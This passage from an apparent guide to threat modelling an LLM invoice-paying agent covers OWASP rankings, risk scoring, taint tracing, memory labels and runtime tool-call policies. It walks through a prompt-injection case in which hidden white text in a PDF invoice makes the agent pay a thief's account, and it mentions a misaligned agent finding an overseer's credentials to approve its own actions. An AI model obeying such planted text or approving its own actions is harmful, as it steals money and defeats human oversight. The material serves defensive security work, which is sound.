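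The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes the other two. The *AI Exchange* is a 384-page guide that sorts threats by whether they arrive through the model's input, during development or while the system is running, and matches them to controls. A team using the guide goes through the list and drops the threats that can't apply. In OWASP's example, an attack that identifies people in the training data is irrelevant if the training set contains no data about people. The team also checks which controls are the vendor's responsibility. OWASP says the guide shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act, so reviewers may know its vocabulary.

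The Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter. The 2026 edition appeared in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. prompt injection;
2. sensitive information disclosure;
3. excessive agency;
4. supply chain risks;
5. data and model poisoning;
6. unbounded consumption, or running up costs and exhausting the service;
7. misinformation;
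8. hidden context exposure, such as leaking the developer's instructions;
9. vector and embedding weaknesses, meaning flaws in the index the model searches;
10. improper output handling, or passing the model's output unchecked to other software.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its main causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For the invoice agent, this suggests asking whether it needs to write emails at all, whether it needs to see the whole register, and which payments it can make without approval.

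A team shouldn't read the ranking as a table of likelihoods. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, explain that the votes of about 29 practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. They compared the votes with 6,639 labelled incidents from public databases and found weak agreement, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first and persistent memory poisoning fourth, but the incident data placed them twelfth and sixteenth.

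Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the databases also miss whatever companies don't disclose, so the low counts are weak evidence in either direction. Memory poisoning is not in the published ten, although it is one of the invoice agent's main dangers. OWASP (2026) cross-references the list to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and a team building an agent should consult both.

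### When another method works better

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages, from business objectives to an analysis of risk and impact. It ties each technical threat to a business loss, but Beyer calls it heavyweight and dependent on expertise. It would suit a bank whose agent handles millions of payments better than the accounts department here.

LINDDUN follows STRIDE's structure but covers privacy. Its letters stand for linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. LINDDUN treats non-repudiation as a threat, although it is a security goal in STRIDE. Proof of who ordered a payment protects the company, but the same kind of proof could ruin someone who writes to a whistleblowing service. The invoice agent handles the bank details of some self-employed people, so a short LINDDUN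 analysis is worthwhile. A recruitment or health agent needs a full one.

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. It doesn't help a team discover goals, but it is good for examining one serious threat in depth. For a thief who wants the company's money, the tree might be:

- Money reaches the thief's account, if either
  - the agent requests a payment to that account, *and* the payment service accepts it; or
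  - the register contains that account, because either
    - an employee entered it after a fraudulent phone call, *or*
    - an intruder edited the register.

The first branch needs both conditions, so the company can close it at the payment service without making the model reliable.

### One threat in full

Suppose a PDF invoice contains a line of white text on a white background. The line is a notice that the supplier's bank has changed and an instruction for the agent to pay this invoice and all outstanding ones to a new account. A person can't see this line, but the application extracts it with the rest of the text and passes everything to the model, which outputs a request to pay the new account. The payment service accepts any account number in a valid request from the agent, so it sends the money.

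The thief could also omit the order and write, in plain sight, "Our bank details have changed." This statement is false, but it contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions isn't designed to stop it. An honest clerk might believe it too. The company needs a control that works against both versions.

The team rates the threat on two five-point scales. Likelihood runs from 1 (less than once in 20 years) to 5 (monthly or more), and impact from 1 (under €1,000) to 5 (over €1 million). The team expects several such attempts a year and assumes that some would succeed, so it sets likelihood at 4. The outstanding invoices total a few hundred thousand euros, so impact is also 4. Many companies would multiply the two and record a risk of 16 out of 25.

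The objection to multiplying the scores is that they are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. Impact 4 is worse than impact 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Two threats can therefore have the same product and very different costs. With likelihood multiplied by impact, a €2 million loss once in 25 years scores 1 × 5 = 5 and costs €80,000 a year on average. A €500 loss every month scores 5 × 1 = 5 and costs €6,000 a year.

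Even the ranking of threats can depend on the numbers used as labels. A threat with likelihood 4 and impact 3 scores 12, ahead of one with likelihood 2 and impact 5, which scores 10. If the team relabels the five impact levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the levels stay in the same order, but the scores become 16 and 32, so the second threat moves ahead even though neither threat has changed.

The simplest alternative is to keep the two scales but not multiply them. The company decides in advance what each combination requires, for example that any threat with impact 4 or 5 and likelihood 3 or more needs a control before release. Another alternative, which Beyer proposes, is to base the rating on the invariants, so that a threat ranks high if it breaks a property that must always hold.

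A company can also estimate real quantities. The FAIR Institute's *Assessing and Addressing AI Risks* recommends describing each risk by how often it happens and how much it costs. If 12 such invoices arrive in a year, the agent obeys 5% of them, and each one it obeys costs the company €100,000, the expected loss is €60,000 a year. A careful analyst would use ranges instead of single figures.

The 5% is the weak point because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from failures will need fewer. It is therefore safer for the team to assume, as *Securing Agentic AI* advises, that prompt injection will succeed. OWASP recommends the same and tells designers to limit what the model's outputs can reach.

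The team has to rate threats in the context of its own system, whatever method it uses. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores the same risk, an attacker wasting the victim's paid model usage, higher in one scenario than in its general list, because the attacker in that scenario needs no privileges. A team that copied a severity score from a catalogue would miss this difference. Microsoft's rating scheme, DREAD, fell out of use because its scores were too subjective.

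### The response and the finished record

The team considers three controls. A filter for hidden text is easy to add, but it misses the visible version. Approval by the clerk helps if the screen shows the requested account next to the one in the register, though a busy clerk may still click through. Under the third control, the payment service rejects any account that isn't in the register. This doesn't depend on the model or the clerk's attention, and it also stops the attack when the thief's account number comes from a memory note. The drawback is that an employee has to update the register by hand whenever an honest supplier changes banks. The team adopts the third control and keeps clerk approval for large payments.

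| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | T-07 |
| Threat | Text in an invoice makes the agent pay an unverified account |
| Path in the diagram | Invoice (S3) to application to payment request (K1), directly or through memory (K3) |
| Categories | Tampering, elevation of privilege; OWASP 2026 numbers 1 and 3 |
| Attacker and access needed | Anyone who can email the company |
| Asset and invariant | Company money; payments go only to verified accounts |
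| Assumption | The model may obey or believe any text it reads |
| Rating before controls | Likelihood 4, impact 4 |
| Response | Reduce |
| Controls | Payment service refuses accounts outside the register; agent can't edit the register; employee phones the supplier on the number already on file before changing an entry; clerk approves large payments |
| Evidence | Test in which the agent requests an unregistered account and the service refuses |
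| Rating after controls | Likelihood 2, impact 4 |
| Residual risk | A thief deceives or bribes the employee who updates the register |
| Owner | Head of accounts, who accepted the risk on 3 November 2026 |
| Review | Yearly, and after any change to the model, tools or payment service |

The assumption is one of the most useful fields, because a later reader can use it to see when the entry stops being valid. The residual risk should describe what can still go wrong, since the head of accounts can't base a decision on "low" alone. A dishonest supplier whose account is already in the register could still use hidden text to get paid twice. This threat needs its own entry, because the control in T-07 doesn't address it.

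### What a successful check leaves open

The control in T-07 checks that an account is in the register. It doesn't check that the account still belongs to the supplier. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, study this kind of problem, in which a check works correctly but establishes less than the receiving part of the system relies on. They write Φ(*A*) for what a successful check establishes about an item *A*, and *R*(*A*) for what the receiver needs to be true. There is a gap if the first doesn't imply the second:

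Φ(*A*) ⊭ *R*(*A*).

Kim and colleagues looked at 81 publicly reported incidents from 2014 to 2025 and excluded six in which the check was missing or broken. They sorted what the checks had left open in the other 75 into four dimensions, and most incidents involved several:

| Dimension | Question left open | Incidents | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is behind the item? | 64 (85.3%) | The email comes from the supplier's real mailbox, but a thief is writing |
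| Spatial | Where can it reach? | 62 (82.7%) | An outgoing email has a valid address, but the recipient shouldn't see the data |
| Interpretation | What will it cause? | 59 (78.7%) | The PDF is well formed, but the model treats its text as an order |
| Temporal | Is it still true? | 40 (53.3%) | An employee verified the account last year, but the supplier has since closed it |

Kim and colleagues' main example is the SolarWinds attack. Intruders altered the company's software just before compilation, so the product carried a valid signature, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. An analyst using STRIDE would list tampering and suggest code signing, which SolarWinds already had. Kim and colleagues ask what the signature does not prove, and conclude that the company needed to prove that the finished program matched its source code. Customers gained nothing by checking the signature again,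 because it could not show whether the program matched the source code.

Kim and colleagues selected incidents in which a check had passed, so the percentages don't show how common such gaps are among attacks in general. They also applied the method only in hindsight, and they acknowledge that two analysts may find different gaps in the same design. Still, asking what a successful check leaves open takes a few minutes per control, and for T-07 it identifies the residual risk.

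### Threats to the person who approves

If the clerk's approval is a control, attackers have a reason to target the clerk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Ditz and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, built a threat model of that oversight. Their diagram treats the overseer as a process that exchanges data with the AI system, its users, a supporting IT system, management and an advisory board. The diagram has five boundaries where privileges change.

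Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, they list four conditions for effective oversight as assets to protect. Each suggests an attack on the clerk:

- The overseer must understand what the system is doing. A hostile invoice could make the agent write a reassuring summary that leaves out the new account.
- The overseer must be able to intervene. An attacker could take the approval page offline while payments continue.
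- The overseer must be in control of their own actions. A thief could threaten the clerk, or steal the clerk's password and approve the payment in the clerk's name.
- The overseer must have the right intentions. A thief could bribe the clerk.

They also count the AI system as a possible attacker, since a misaligned agent might find an overseer's credentials and approve its own actions. This is easy to guard against in the invoice agent, because the application can keep the clerk's credentials where no tool can reach them. The approval page should also take the account number from the payment request, not from the model's summary, and payments should stop if the page is unavailable.

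Ditz and colleagues recommend training, encryption, intrusion detection and red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks the system. They analysed an abstract design and didn't rate the threats or test the measures, so their model is a list of things to check in a real system.

### How complete and consistent threat models are

The available evidence suggests that threat models miss many threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, which found that STRIDE takes a relatively long time to apply and that analysts using it tend to overlook threats. They also cite work by Mbaka and colleagues suggesting that written descriptions of the system and its threats can be more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis is complete. A team should therefore keep the written descriptions as well as the diagram.

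Their own study is especially relevant because the email system they examined resembles the invoice agent. They searched the literature, narrowed 337 papers to eight and applied three AI-specific methods to the system. They then compared the results with the nine applicable categories in OWASP's 2025 Top 10. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three and missed prompt injection. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, which draws on ATLAS and the AI Exchange, covered four each. None of the three methods identified supply chain problems, excessive agency, improper output handling, leaked system prompts or misinformation.

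The study covered one system, and the researchers themselves judged which findings matched which categories. The gaps are still worrying for agents, because excessive agency concerns what a system can do after someone has fooled it. Seven of the company's developers read the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with software support, and one developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They asked for templates and a link to their ticketing system. None of them had applied the methods, so their answers reflect expectations and don't show which methods they would keep using.

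### Drafts by language models

A language model can list many threats in seconds, but it is hard to know which ones to believe. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked eight open models which STRIDE categories applied to six threats to 5G mobile networks, given a description of each. They tested 52 configurations, with and without worked examples, and repeated each prompt ten times when the settings allowed random variation. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Extra training on security or telecoms texts didn't reliably help. Some answers contained invented categories or explanations that contradicted the chosen category, and models often failed to indicate uncertainty.

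These models were small and much weaker than those a company would use at the end of 2026, so the result is little evidence of how well current models perform. The task was also narrower than threat modelling, since the researchers supplied the threats. Pourhanifeh and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which proprietary models sometimes confused the attacker's point of view with the victim's and had trouble with secondary threats.

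Lambros and Wilson provide a second measurement. They had three language models sort their incidents into categories. When people checked the labels, about 93% were right for prompt injection but only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which the models confused with data poisoning. Models seem to do well when a category is clearly defined and badly when categories overlap. The team should therefore check a drafted description of the attack more carefully than its label.

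TRACE (threat actors, roles, assets, critical invariants and edges) sets explicit limits on AI drafting. An edge is any place where data, value or control crosses between domains. Language models may read the source documents, propose entries and draft attack trees. Every entry must link to a source or be marked as an assumption, and people remove or relabel any claim they can't trace. A senior reviewer approves each stage before the next begins, so that one invented component doesn't become the basis for many threats.

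Under TRACE, nobody may use AI output directly for the final version of

- the invariants;
- severity ratings;
- conclusions about collusion;
- claims that an attack would work;
- recommendations.

For the invoice agent, a model could draft T-07 and suggest controls. A person would still decide that payments to unverified accounts are unacceptable, set the rating, and test that the payment service refuses such payments.

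These limits are sensible, but there is little evidence for them yet. Beyer developed TRACE through Oak Security's client work, not a controlled study, and concedes that different analysts may rate the same threat differently. Reviewers may also approve a fluent draft too readily. The ban on AI severity ratings rests on Beyer's judgement that models rate severity unreliably, and better models could weaken that argument. The rule that every entry must link to evidence would still be worth keeping, because human analysts also write down threats to components that don't exist.

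## Tracing data through the workflow by hand

T-07 is in the threat model because someone on the team thought of hidden text in an invoice. A taint trace depends less on someone thinking of each attack. The analyst lists every source and sink, works out which sources can affect which sinks, and records a decision wherever untrusted data could do harm or confidential data could leak. Software can do some of this while an agent runs, but a diagram and a spreadsheet are enough for a system as small as the invoice agent.

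### The procedure

Singapore's Addendum, *Securing Agentic AI*, has the system owner map the agent's workflow and look for points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. Its examples have different levels of autonomy and include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. For tracing, it cites NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a post by the chip company. NVIDIA defines taint tracing as marking a run of the system as having received untrusted data, and then either blocking sensitive tools or requiring a person to authorise them again. On a workflow map, an analyst can do this in four steps:

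1. Draw every model, tool and data store, with arrows for the data passing between them.
2. Mark each point where untrusted data can enter.
3. Follow the arrows and mark every model, tool and output downstream.
4. Place a control wherever a marked path reaches a sensitive tool.

Suppose a bank uses an agent for client onboarding. Applicants upload their own documents, so the documents are untrusted. A model summarises them, which makes the summary untrusted too. A second model turns the summary into a risk score, which is also untrusted, even though it is a number produced by the bank's own software. If the last step opens an account based on the score, an applicant's text can influence the use of a sensitive tool.

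NVIDIA recommends that the designer first check whether rearranging the workflow would keep untrusted data away from the sensitive tool. If not, the designer should look for a way to remove the flow or sanitise the data by stripping out whatever could do harm. The designer should rely on human approval only for flows that can't be removed or sanitised.

The second step requires a definition of "untrusted", and AmChamSG, the American business chamber, wanted more help with this. A workable test is to ask who could have written the data. The company trusts the supplier register because only employees can edit it. But if employees paste text from suppliers' emails into a remarks column in the register, that column is untrusted, even though it is in a trusted database.

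For the fourth step, NVIDIA treats a tool as potentially sensitive if it acts on a user's behalf and needs the user's delegated authority, or if it changes something physical. Payments and outgoing emails clearly qualify, but writing a memory note arguably doesn't, so the analyst should also treat writes to any store the agent will read again as potentially sensitive.

### Why an agent is harder to trace than a fixed workflow

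How far an analyst can get by hand depends on how much the model decides. NVIDIA distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What happens after a request | How to trace it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One call to one model | Nothing to trace beyond the input and output |
| 1 | Several calls in a fixed order | Follow the single path |
| 2 | The model chooses between branches at fixed points | List all paths and examine those with untrusted data |
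| 3 | The model freely decides which tools to call and when to stop | Listing all paths is generally not feasible |

The invoice agent is at level 3. If it can choose among six actions at each step (reading the mailbox, reading the register, reading the memory, saving a note, sending an email or requesting a payment), there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences of ten steps. NVIDIA calls taint tracing at this level "almost intractable" in the general case.

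An analyst can avoid listing the paths by assuming the worst case, in which every source can reach every sink. The invoice agent has four sources and three sinks, so there are 12 pairs to check, however many steps the agent takes. This produces some false alarms, because the agent may never use certain pairs. The pairs also don't show the route the data takes, so the analyst still needs the diagram to decide where to put a control.

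The company could also make the agent less autonomous. Much of its work follows the same order every time: fetch the invoice, find the supplier, compare the amount, request the payment. An ordinary program could run those steps at level 1 and call a model only to read the invoice. The analyst could then trace the single path completely, but the clerk could no longer give the agent unusual tasks.

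### The 12 pairs

Each item of data gets two labels, written here as a pair of digits (*u*, *c*). The digit *u* is 1 if the item is untrusted and 0 if it is trusted, and *c* is 1 if it is confidential and 0 if it isn't. An output is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and confidential if any input is confidential. For two inputs, the rule is

(*u*₁, *c*₁) ⊕ (*u*₂, *c*₂) = (max(*u*₁, *u*₂), max(*c*₁, *c*₂)).

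This is Denning's class-combining operator ⊕ with four security classes. An invoice has the label (1, 0) and a register entry has (0, 1), so anything the agent writes from both has (1, 1).

The company needs a recorded decision when untrusted data can reach any of the three sinks, or when confidential data can leave the company:

| | K1: payment request | K2: outgoing email | K3: memory note |
|---|---|---|---|
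| **S1: clerk's instruction (0, 0)** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **S2: supplier emails (1, 0)** | Decision: untrusted | Decision: untrusted | Decision: untrusted |
| **S3: attached invoices (1, 0)** | Decision: untrusted | Decision: untrusted | Decision: untrusted |
| **S4: supplier register (0, 1)** | Allowed, stays inside | Decision: confidential | Allowed, stays inside |

The emails and invoices account for six decisions and the register for one, so seven of the 12 pairs need one.

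Two digits can't record who may read a piece of data. The table treats invoices as not confidential, but a supplier wouldn't want a competitor to see its prices. The analyst could replace *c* with a list of permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues do, or deal with the problem in the decision for S3 to K2, which the company has to make anyway.

### What happens when email and register share a context

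The table treats each source separately, but the model doesn't. When the clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoices, the label of the context changes as the agent reads:

| What the agent reads | Label of that item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's instruction | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Email and invoice | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Register entry | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

From then on, the simple rule labels every output (1, 1), because it never changes a 1 back to a 0. Even a payment that the clerk dictated in full is untrusted, because the invoice could have affected it. If the payment service accepted only trusted requests and the mail server accepted only non-confidential emails, the agent could not pay bills or answer suppliers.

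Changing the order helps with some tasks. The agent can acknowledge an email before it opens the register, while the context is still (1, 0), so the acknowledgement can't leak bank details. But it can't pay an invoice before reading it, so for payments the designer has to decide where each part of the request may come from. A payment request needs a supplier, an account and an amount, and only the amount has to come from the invoice.

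### Four remedies and what they leave open

The model can send the payment service a supplier number, and the service can then look up the account in the register. This way, an account number in an invoice can't reach the payment request. This is stricter than the control in T-07, which lets the agent propose an account and rejects any that isn't in the register. The model also doesn't need to see bank details to make a payment, so its context can stay non-confidential.

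Hostile text can still influence which supplier number the model sends. A dishonest supplier already in the register could try to have a competitor's invoice paid to itself. Every account number would be trusted, but untrusted text would have determined which one was used. This is the kind of implicit flow that Denning described.

**The application can extract the amount as a number.** A separate model with no tools reads the invoice, and the application accepts only a number from it, say between €0.01 and €50,000.00. That allows 5 million values, or about 22 bits, which is far too little to encode a sentence telling the agent what to do. The remedy works only if the invoice's text, which contains the hidden instruction, stays out of the main agent's context.

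A format check shows that a value is an amount, but not that the company owes it. If the company owes €4,900 and the invoice is for €9,400, the number still passes. To endorse the amount, the company could compare it with the purchase order, which one of its own employees wrote. The order also names the supplier, so the comparison stops the dishonest supplier in the previous example, but it doesn't show that the goods arrived.

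The application takes the recipient's email address from the register, so an invoice can't make the agent write to a stranger. But an email to the right supplier can still contain another supplier's bank details, so the company also needs a rule for the content.

When the agent confirms a supplier's account number, the application could fill in a template with the last four digits of that supplier's own account. This is a declassification, provided the digits and the address come from the same register entry. The company accepts that a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox will see the four digits.

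**Another remedy is to have the clerk approve payments.** Approval is an endorsement by a person, and it can catch problems that no format check would, such as an invoice from a supplier that went out of business. In its comments on the draft Addendum, AmChamSG asked how organisations should decide what oversight is "adequate" for irreversible decisions, and how to apply it at the speed agents act. A busy clerk may approve payments without checking them, so it is better to use the other remedies first and send the clerk only large payments and those that don't match an order.

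The approval must also apply to exactly what the clerk saw. If the agent changes the request afterwards, the clerk has not approved the new version.

With these remedies, the company can record its seven decisions:

| Pair | Decision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| S2 to K1 | Block: no part of a payment request comes from the text of an email | An email may persuade the clerk to order a payment |
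| S3 to K1 | Endorse the amount if it matches the purchase order | The goods may not have arrived |
| S2 to K2 and S3 to K2 | Let the text affect only which template the agent uses | The agent may send the wrong template |
| S2 to K3 and S3 to K3 | Allow the note, but keep the label "untrusted" | The note may mislead a person who reads it |
| S4 to K2 | Declassify the last four digits of the supplier's own account | Whoever controls the supplier's mailbox can read them |

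### Memory

The decision about K3 affects the next session, when the agent reads its notes back and the sink becomes a source. This adds three pairs to the table, one from memory to each sink, and all three need a decision if any note could contain untrusted text. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that writing hostile content to memory turns an attack on a single run into a lasting problem.

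The label must therefore be stored with the note. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a way to protect agents' memory, identifies this gap in Fides, the system Costa and colleagues built, which tracks labels during a run but erases them when the run ends. If the invoice agent worked this way, the thief's notice about a new bank account would be labelled untrusted on Monday but have no label a week later. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry so that the label persists across sessions.

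The problem gets worse when agents save a language model's summary instead of the original text, as many do. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarizing can remove both the suspicious wording and the record of where the text came from, while keeping the part that triggers the harmful action. An email that says "Our bank details have changed, please use this account from now on" might become the note "Supplier 114 is paid at this account", which reads like a fact from the company's own records.

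The paper's principle is that condensing a memory must not give it more authority than its source had. Its proposed system stores five things with each memory:

- the source;
- the trust level;
- the history of transformations;
- risk labels;
- whether the memory derives from outside observations.

When the agent calls a tool, the system checks where the arguments in the call came from. For the invoice agent, the origin of the account number would matter, not whether some other note in the context came from a trusted person.

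*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, includes a simpler and stricter policy. It divides the tools into sources, such as reading emails, and sinks, such as sending them. Once a session has used a source, every memory it writes is tainted, and a later session that retrieves a tainted memory can't use a sink. The paper proves that, under this policy, no series of hostile emails can cause a successful call to a sink in such a session. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, because the program around the model keeps the labels. The policy would have stopped the thief's payment if the company counted the payment service as a sink. But it would also stop every payment in any session that retrieved a harmless note about an honest supplier's holiday closure.

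Most companies would therefore want some way to endorse a note. In *PerMIT* (2026), another design for agent memory, nobody can change the label of an existing entry. To produce a trusted version of an untrusted entry, the system must display the entry and have someone or something confirm it. The system then creates a new, trusted copy of exactly what it displayed and leaves the untrusted original in place. An auditor can see when the entry was confirmed and what was on the screen.

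The paper acknowledges that everything then depends on that one decision. If the clerk confirms the thief's account number because the note looks plausible, the company ends up trusting a false note. Confirming bank details should require the same phone call to the supplier as changing the register.

Confidential data can also leak through an agent's memory. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. Nothing in the user's request suggests that the report will contain a secret. The invoice agent's table allows S4 to K3 because the note stays inside the company, but this is safe only if the note keeps its confidential label.

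### Messages between agents

Suppose the company splits the invoice agent in two. A reading agent handles the emails and invoices and writes to suppliers, and a paying agent has access to the register and the payment service. Hostile text can still reach a payment if the reading agent sends the paying agent a free-text summary of each invoice. The summary is untrusted by the same rule as before, and so is everything the paying agent writes after reading it. A designer can easily miss this because the summary comes from one of the company's own agents.

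Confidential data can travel the other way, from the paying agent to the reading agent. If the paying agent replies that the account on the invoice doesn't match the one on file, and includes the number on file, the reading agent now has a register entry in its context and can email it to the supplier. The path from S4 to K2 still exists after the split, though it is longer.

The split does help if the agents exchange only fixed fields. The reading agent could send an order number and an amount, and the paying agent could answer "paid" or "refused". The company would still have to check the two values against the purchase order, because an attacker who controls the reading agent can choose both. Everything sent by another company's agent, such as a supplier's billing agent, is untrusted, however the sender labels it.

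### The trace record

Each pair that needs a decision gets its own record. The record for S3 to K1 might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F-02 |
| Source, and who can write to it | Attached invoices (S3); anyone who can email the company |
| Sink and possible harm | Payment request (K1); the company pays money it doesn't owe |
| Path | Mailbox, extraction model, application, payment service |
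| Labels at the source | Untrusted, not confidential |
| Changes on the way | The extraction model turns the invoice into an order number and an amount |
| Labels on arrival | Untrusted, not confidential |
| Decision | Endorse both values |
| Check | The order exists and is still unpaid, and its amount equals the amount on the invoice |
| What the check leaves open | The goods may not have arrived; an employee may have written a false order |
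| Where the label is kept | In the application's payment log, which the model can't edit |
| Evidence | Tests with a wrong amount, an unknown order number and an invoice containing instructions |
| Related threat | T-07 |
| Owner | Head of accounts, who approved the decision on 10 November 2026 |
| Review | After any change to the extraction model, the order system or the payment service |

The analyst should also keep the full table of pairs, including those that need no decision. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether the analyst considered the path from the register to memory and allowed it, or forgot about it.

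### Common mistakes

A trace can't follow data from a source that nobody listed, and some sources are easy to overlook. The clerk's instruction is trusted unless the clerk pastes a supplier's email into it. An error message from the payment service may repeat the payment reference, which the supplier wrote. A remedy can also add a source, as when comparing amounts with purchase orders brings in the order records, which need their own row in the table. The trace also doesn't examine the model, although poisoned training data could have changed its behaviour.

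Analysts can miss sinks in the same way. The invoice agent's table lists three, but the application also sends the whole context to the model vendor, which is outside the company. If the context contains register entries, confidential data leaves the company every time the model runs. The company can add the vendor as a fourth sink and declassify the data based on the terms of the contract, or keep bank details out of the context.

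Labels often get lost when data moves into storage that has no field for them. For example, a developer might export the agent's notes to a spreadsheet, keeping only the text, and then import them into a new version of the agent. The safe default is to treat anything without a label as both untrusted and confidential.

Unexplained endorsements are probably the hardest mistake to spot later, because the record looks complete. If an entry contains only the word "validated" or "sanitised", a reviewer can't see what someone checked, repeat the check or judge whether it was enough. An endorsement can also cover too much. For example, a matching purchase order justifies trusting the amount on an invoice, but not the sentence below it about a new bank account.

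## Tracing data with program analysis and runtime labels

A trace made by hand describes a system's design. It doesn't show whether the code follows that design, or which data reached the payment service on a given day. Static analysis helps check the code by looking for paths from sources to sinks before the program runs. Runtime labels travel with the data while the agent works, so the application can refuse a tool call. Other methods estimate which inputs influenced a model's output. They raise fewer false alarms but provide weaker evidence.

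### Static analysis

An analyst gives a static analyser such as CodeQL a list of sources and a list of sinks. The tool works out how values pass between variables and functions, then searches for a path from a source to a sink. For the invoice agent, it might report that the text of an email passes through two helper functions into a database query. It records the path as a list of places in the code, which another person can check line by line.

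A report that contains no path is harder to interpret. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) explains that an analysis can prove a flow never happens only if it is sound, meaning that it covers every flow that could occur in the program. To do this for a large application, analysers compute a flow model of each function once, recording which inputs can affect which outputs, and reuse it at every call. The paper proposes letting a language model guess the flow model and having a conventional analysis verify that the guess leaves nothing out. This is a safe way to use a language model because the record doesn't depend on the guess being right.

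An analyser can't compute a flow model for a call to a language model, because the call has no code to analyse. The program fills the placeholders in a prompt template, for example with the text of an invoice, and gets text back. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL and another common analyser, Semgrep, treat the returned text as opaque and don't mark it as a source, so any path through the model ends there. For the invoice agent, the tool would miss the most important path, from an invoice to a payment request.

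OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, had a flaw (CVE-2026-22175) on the path from incoming messages through the model to command execution. An attacker could send a message containing a command that prints the computer's password file. If the model turned the message into a request to run the command, OpenClaw ran it. Nobody could tell from the code alone whether the model would make that request.

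Xu and colleagues' method, PRISM, classifies how a placeholder's content shows up in the output. They collected 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and an output, using open-source Python programs, and sorted them with 25 labels. The labels take into account the form of the output (prose, structured data or executable code) and how much of the input survives. For an invoice, the five levels of survival might look like this:

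| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | The invoice number reappears in the output |
| The meaning | "Kindly settle at once" becomes "The supplier wants immediate payment" |
| The main points | Three pages become two sentences |
| A signal | The whole invoice becomes the answer "urgent" |
| Nothing | The model ignores an advertisement at the bottom |

PRISM treats a placeholder as harmless only if all its labels mean that none of its content got through. This happens when the model ignores the content, refuses the request, or lacks the information or tools to use it. This was the case for 7% of the pairs. Three language models from different companies assigned the labels, and PRISM kept those that at least two chose.

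The researchers then tested 353 combinations of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as running a database query. Human reviewers had judged 110 of these to be real flows. In the results below, precision is the share of reported flows that are real, recall is the share of real flows that the method reports, and F1 combines the two. The last two rows show the best of four language models.

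| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model about each combination | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM also uses a language model to follow the output through the rest of the code. This step probably accounts for most of the improvement over the first row, since only 26 of the 243 harmless combinations carried "Ignored", the most common label that stops a flow. The exact accuracy is uncertain because the percentages imply about 7 missed flows and 39 false alarms, while the paper's error analysis lists 17 of each.

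PRISM assesses only one recorded output, which is a more serious problem for a security record. A model that ignores a harmless remark on an invoice may still act on a hostile one in the same place. When the reviewers assumed that an attacker controlled the text, they judged four of the 30 combinations labelled "Ignored" to be real flows.

In a separate test on six OpenClaw flaws, PRISM did find every flaw and clear every patched version. These six were the only closed prompt-injection flaws in OpenClaw that the researchers could reproduce, because the other attacks no longer worked on the two models they used. A trace through a model can therefore change when the model changes, even if the code stays the same.

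### How Fides decides on a tool call

Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, tracks data while the agent runs. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the invoice in the newest email.

1. The agent calls the mail tool. A wrapper around the tool labels each field of the result separately. The time of arrival, which the company's own server recorded, is trusted, while the subject, body and attachment are untrusted.
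2. Fides compares these labels with the label of the context, which so far is trusted. Adding the attachment would make the context untrusted, so Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The time of arrival stays visible.
3. The model needs the amount, so it asks a second, quarantined model to extract it. The quarantined model has no tools. Its answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
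4. The main model requests a payment and gives the variable's name in place of the amount. It has decided to pay without reading anything the supplier wrote.
5. Fides replaces the name with the stored amount. The decision to pay has the label "trusted" and the amount has the label "untrusted".
6. An ordinary program, the policy engine, compares these labels with the policy for the payment tool and then allows or refuses the call.

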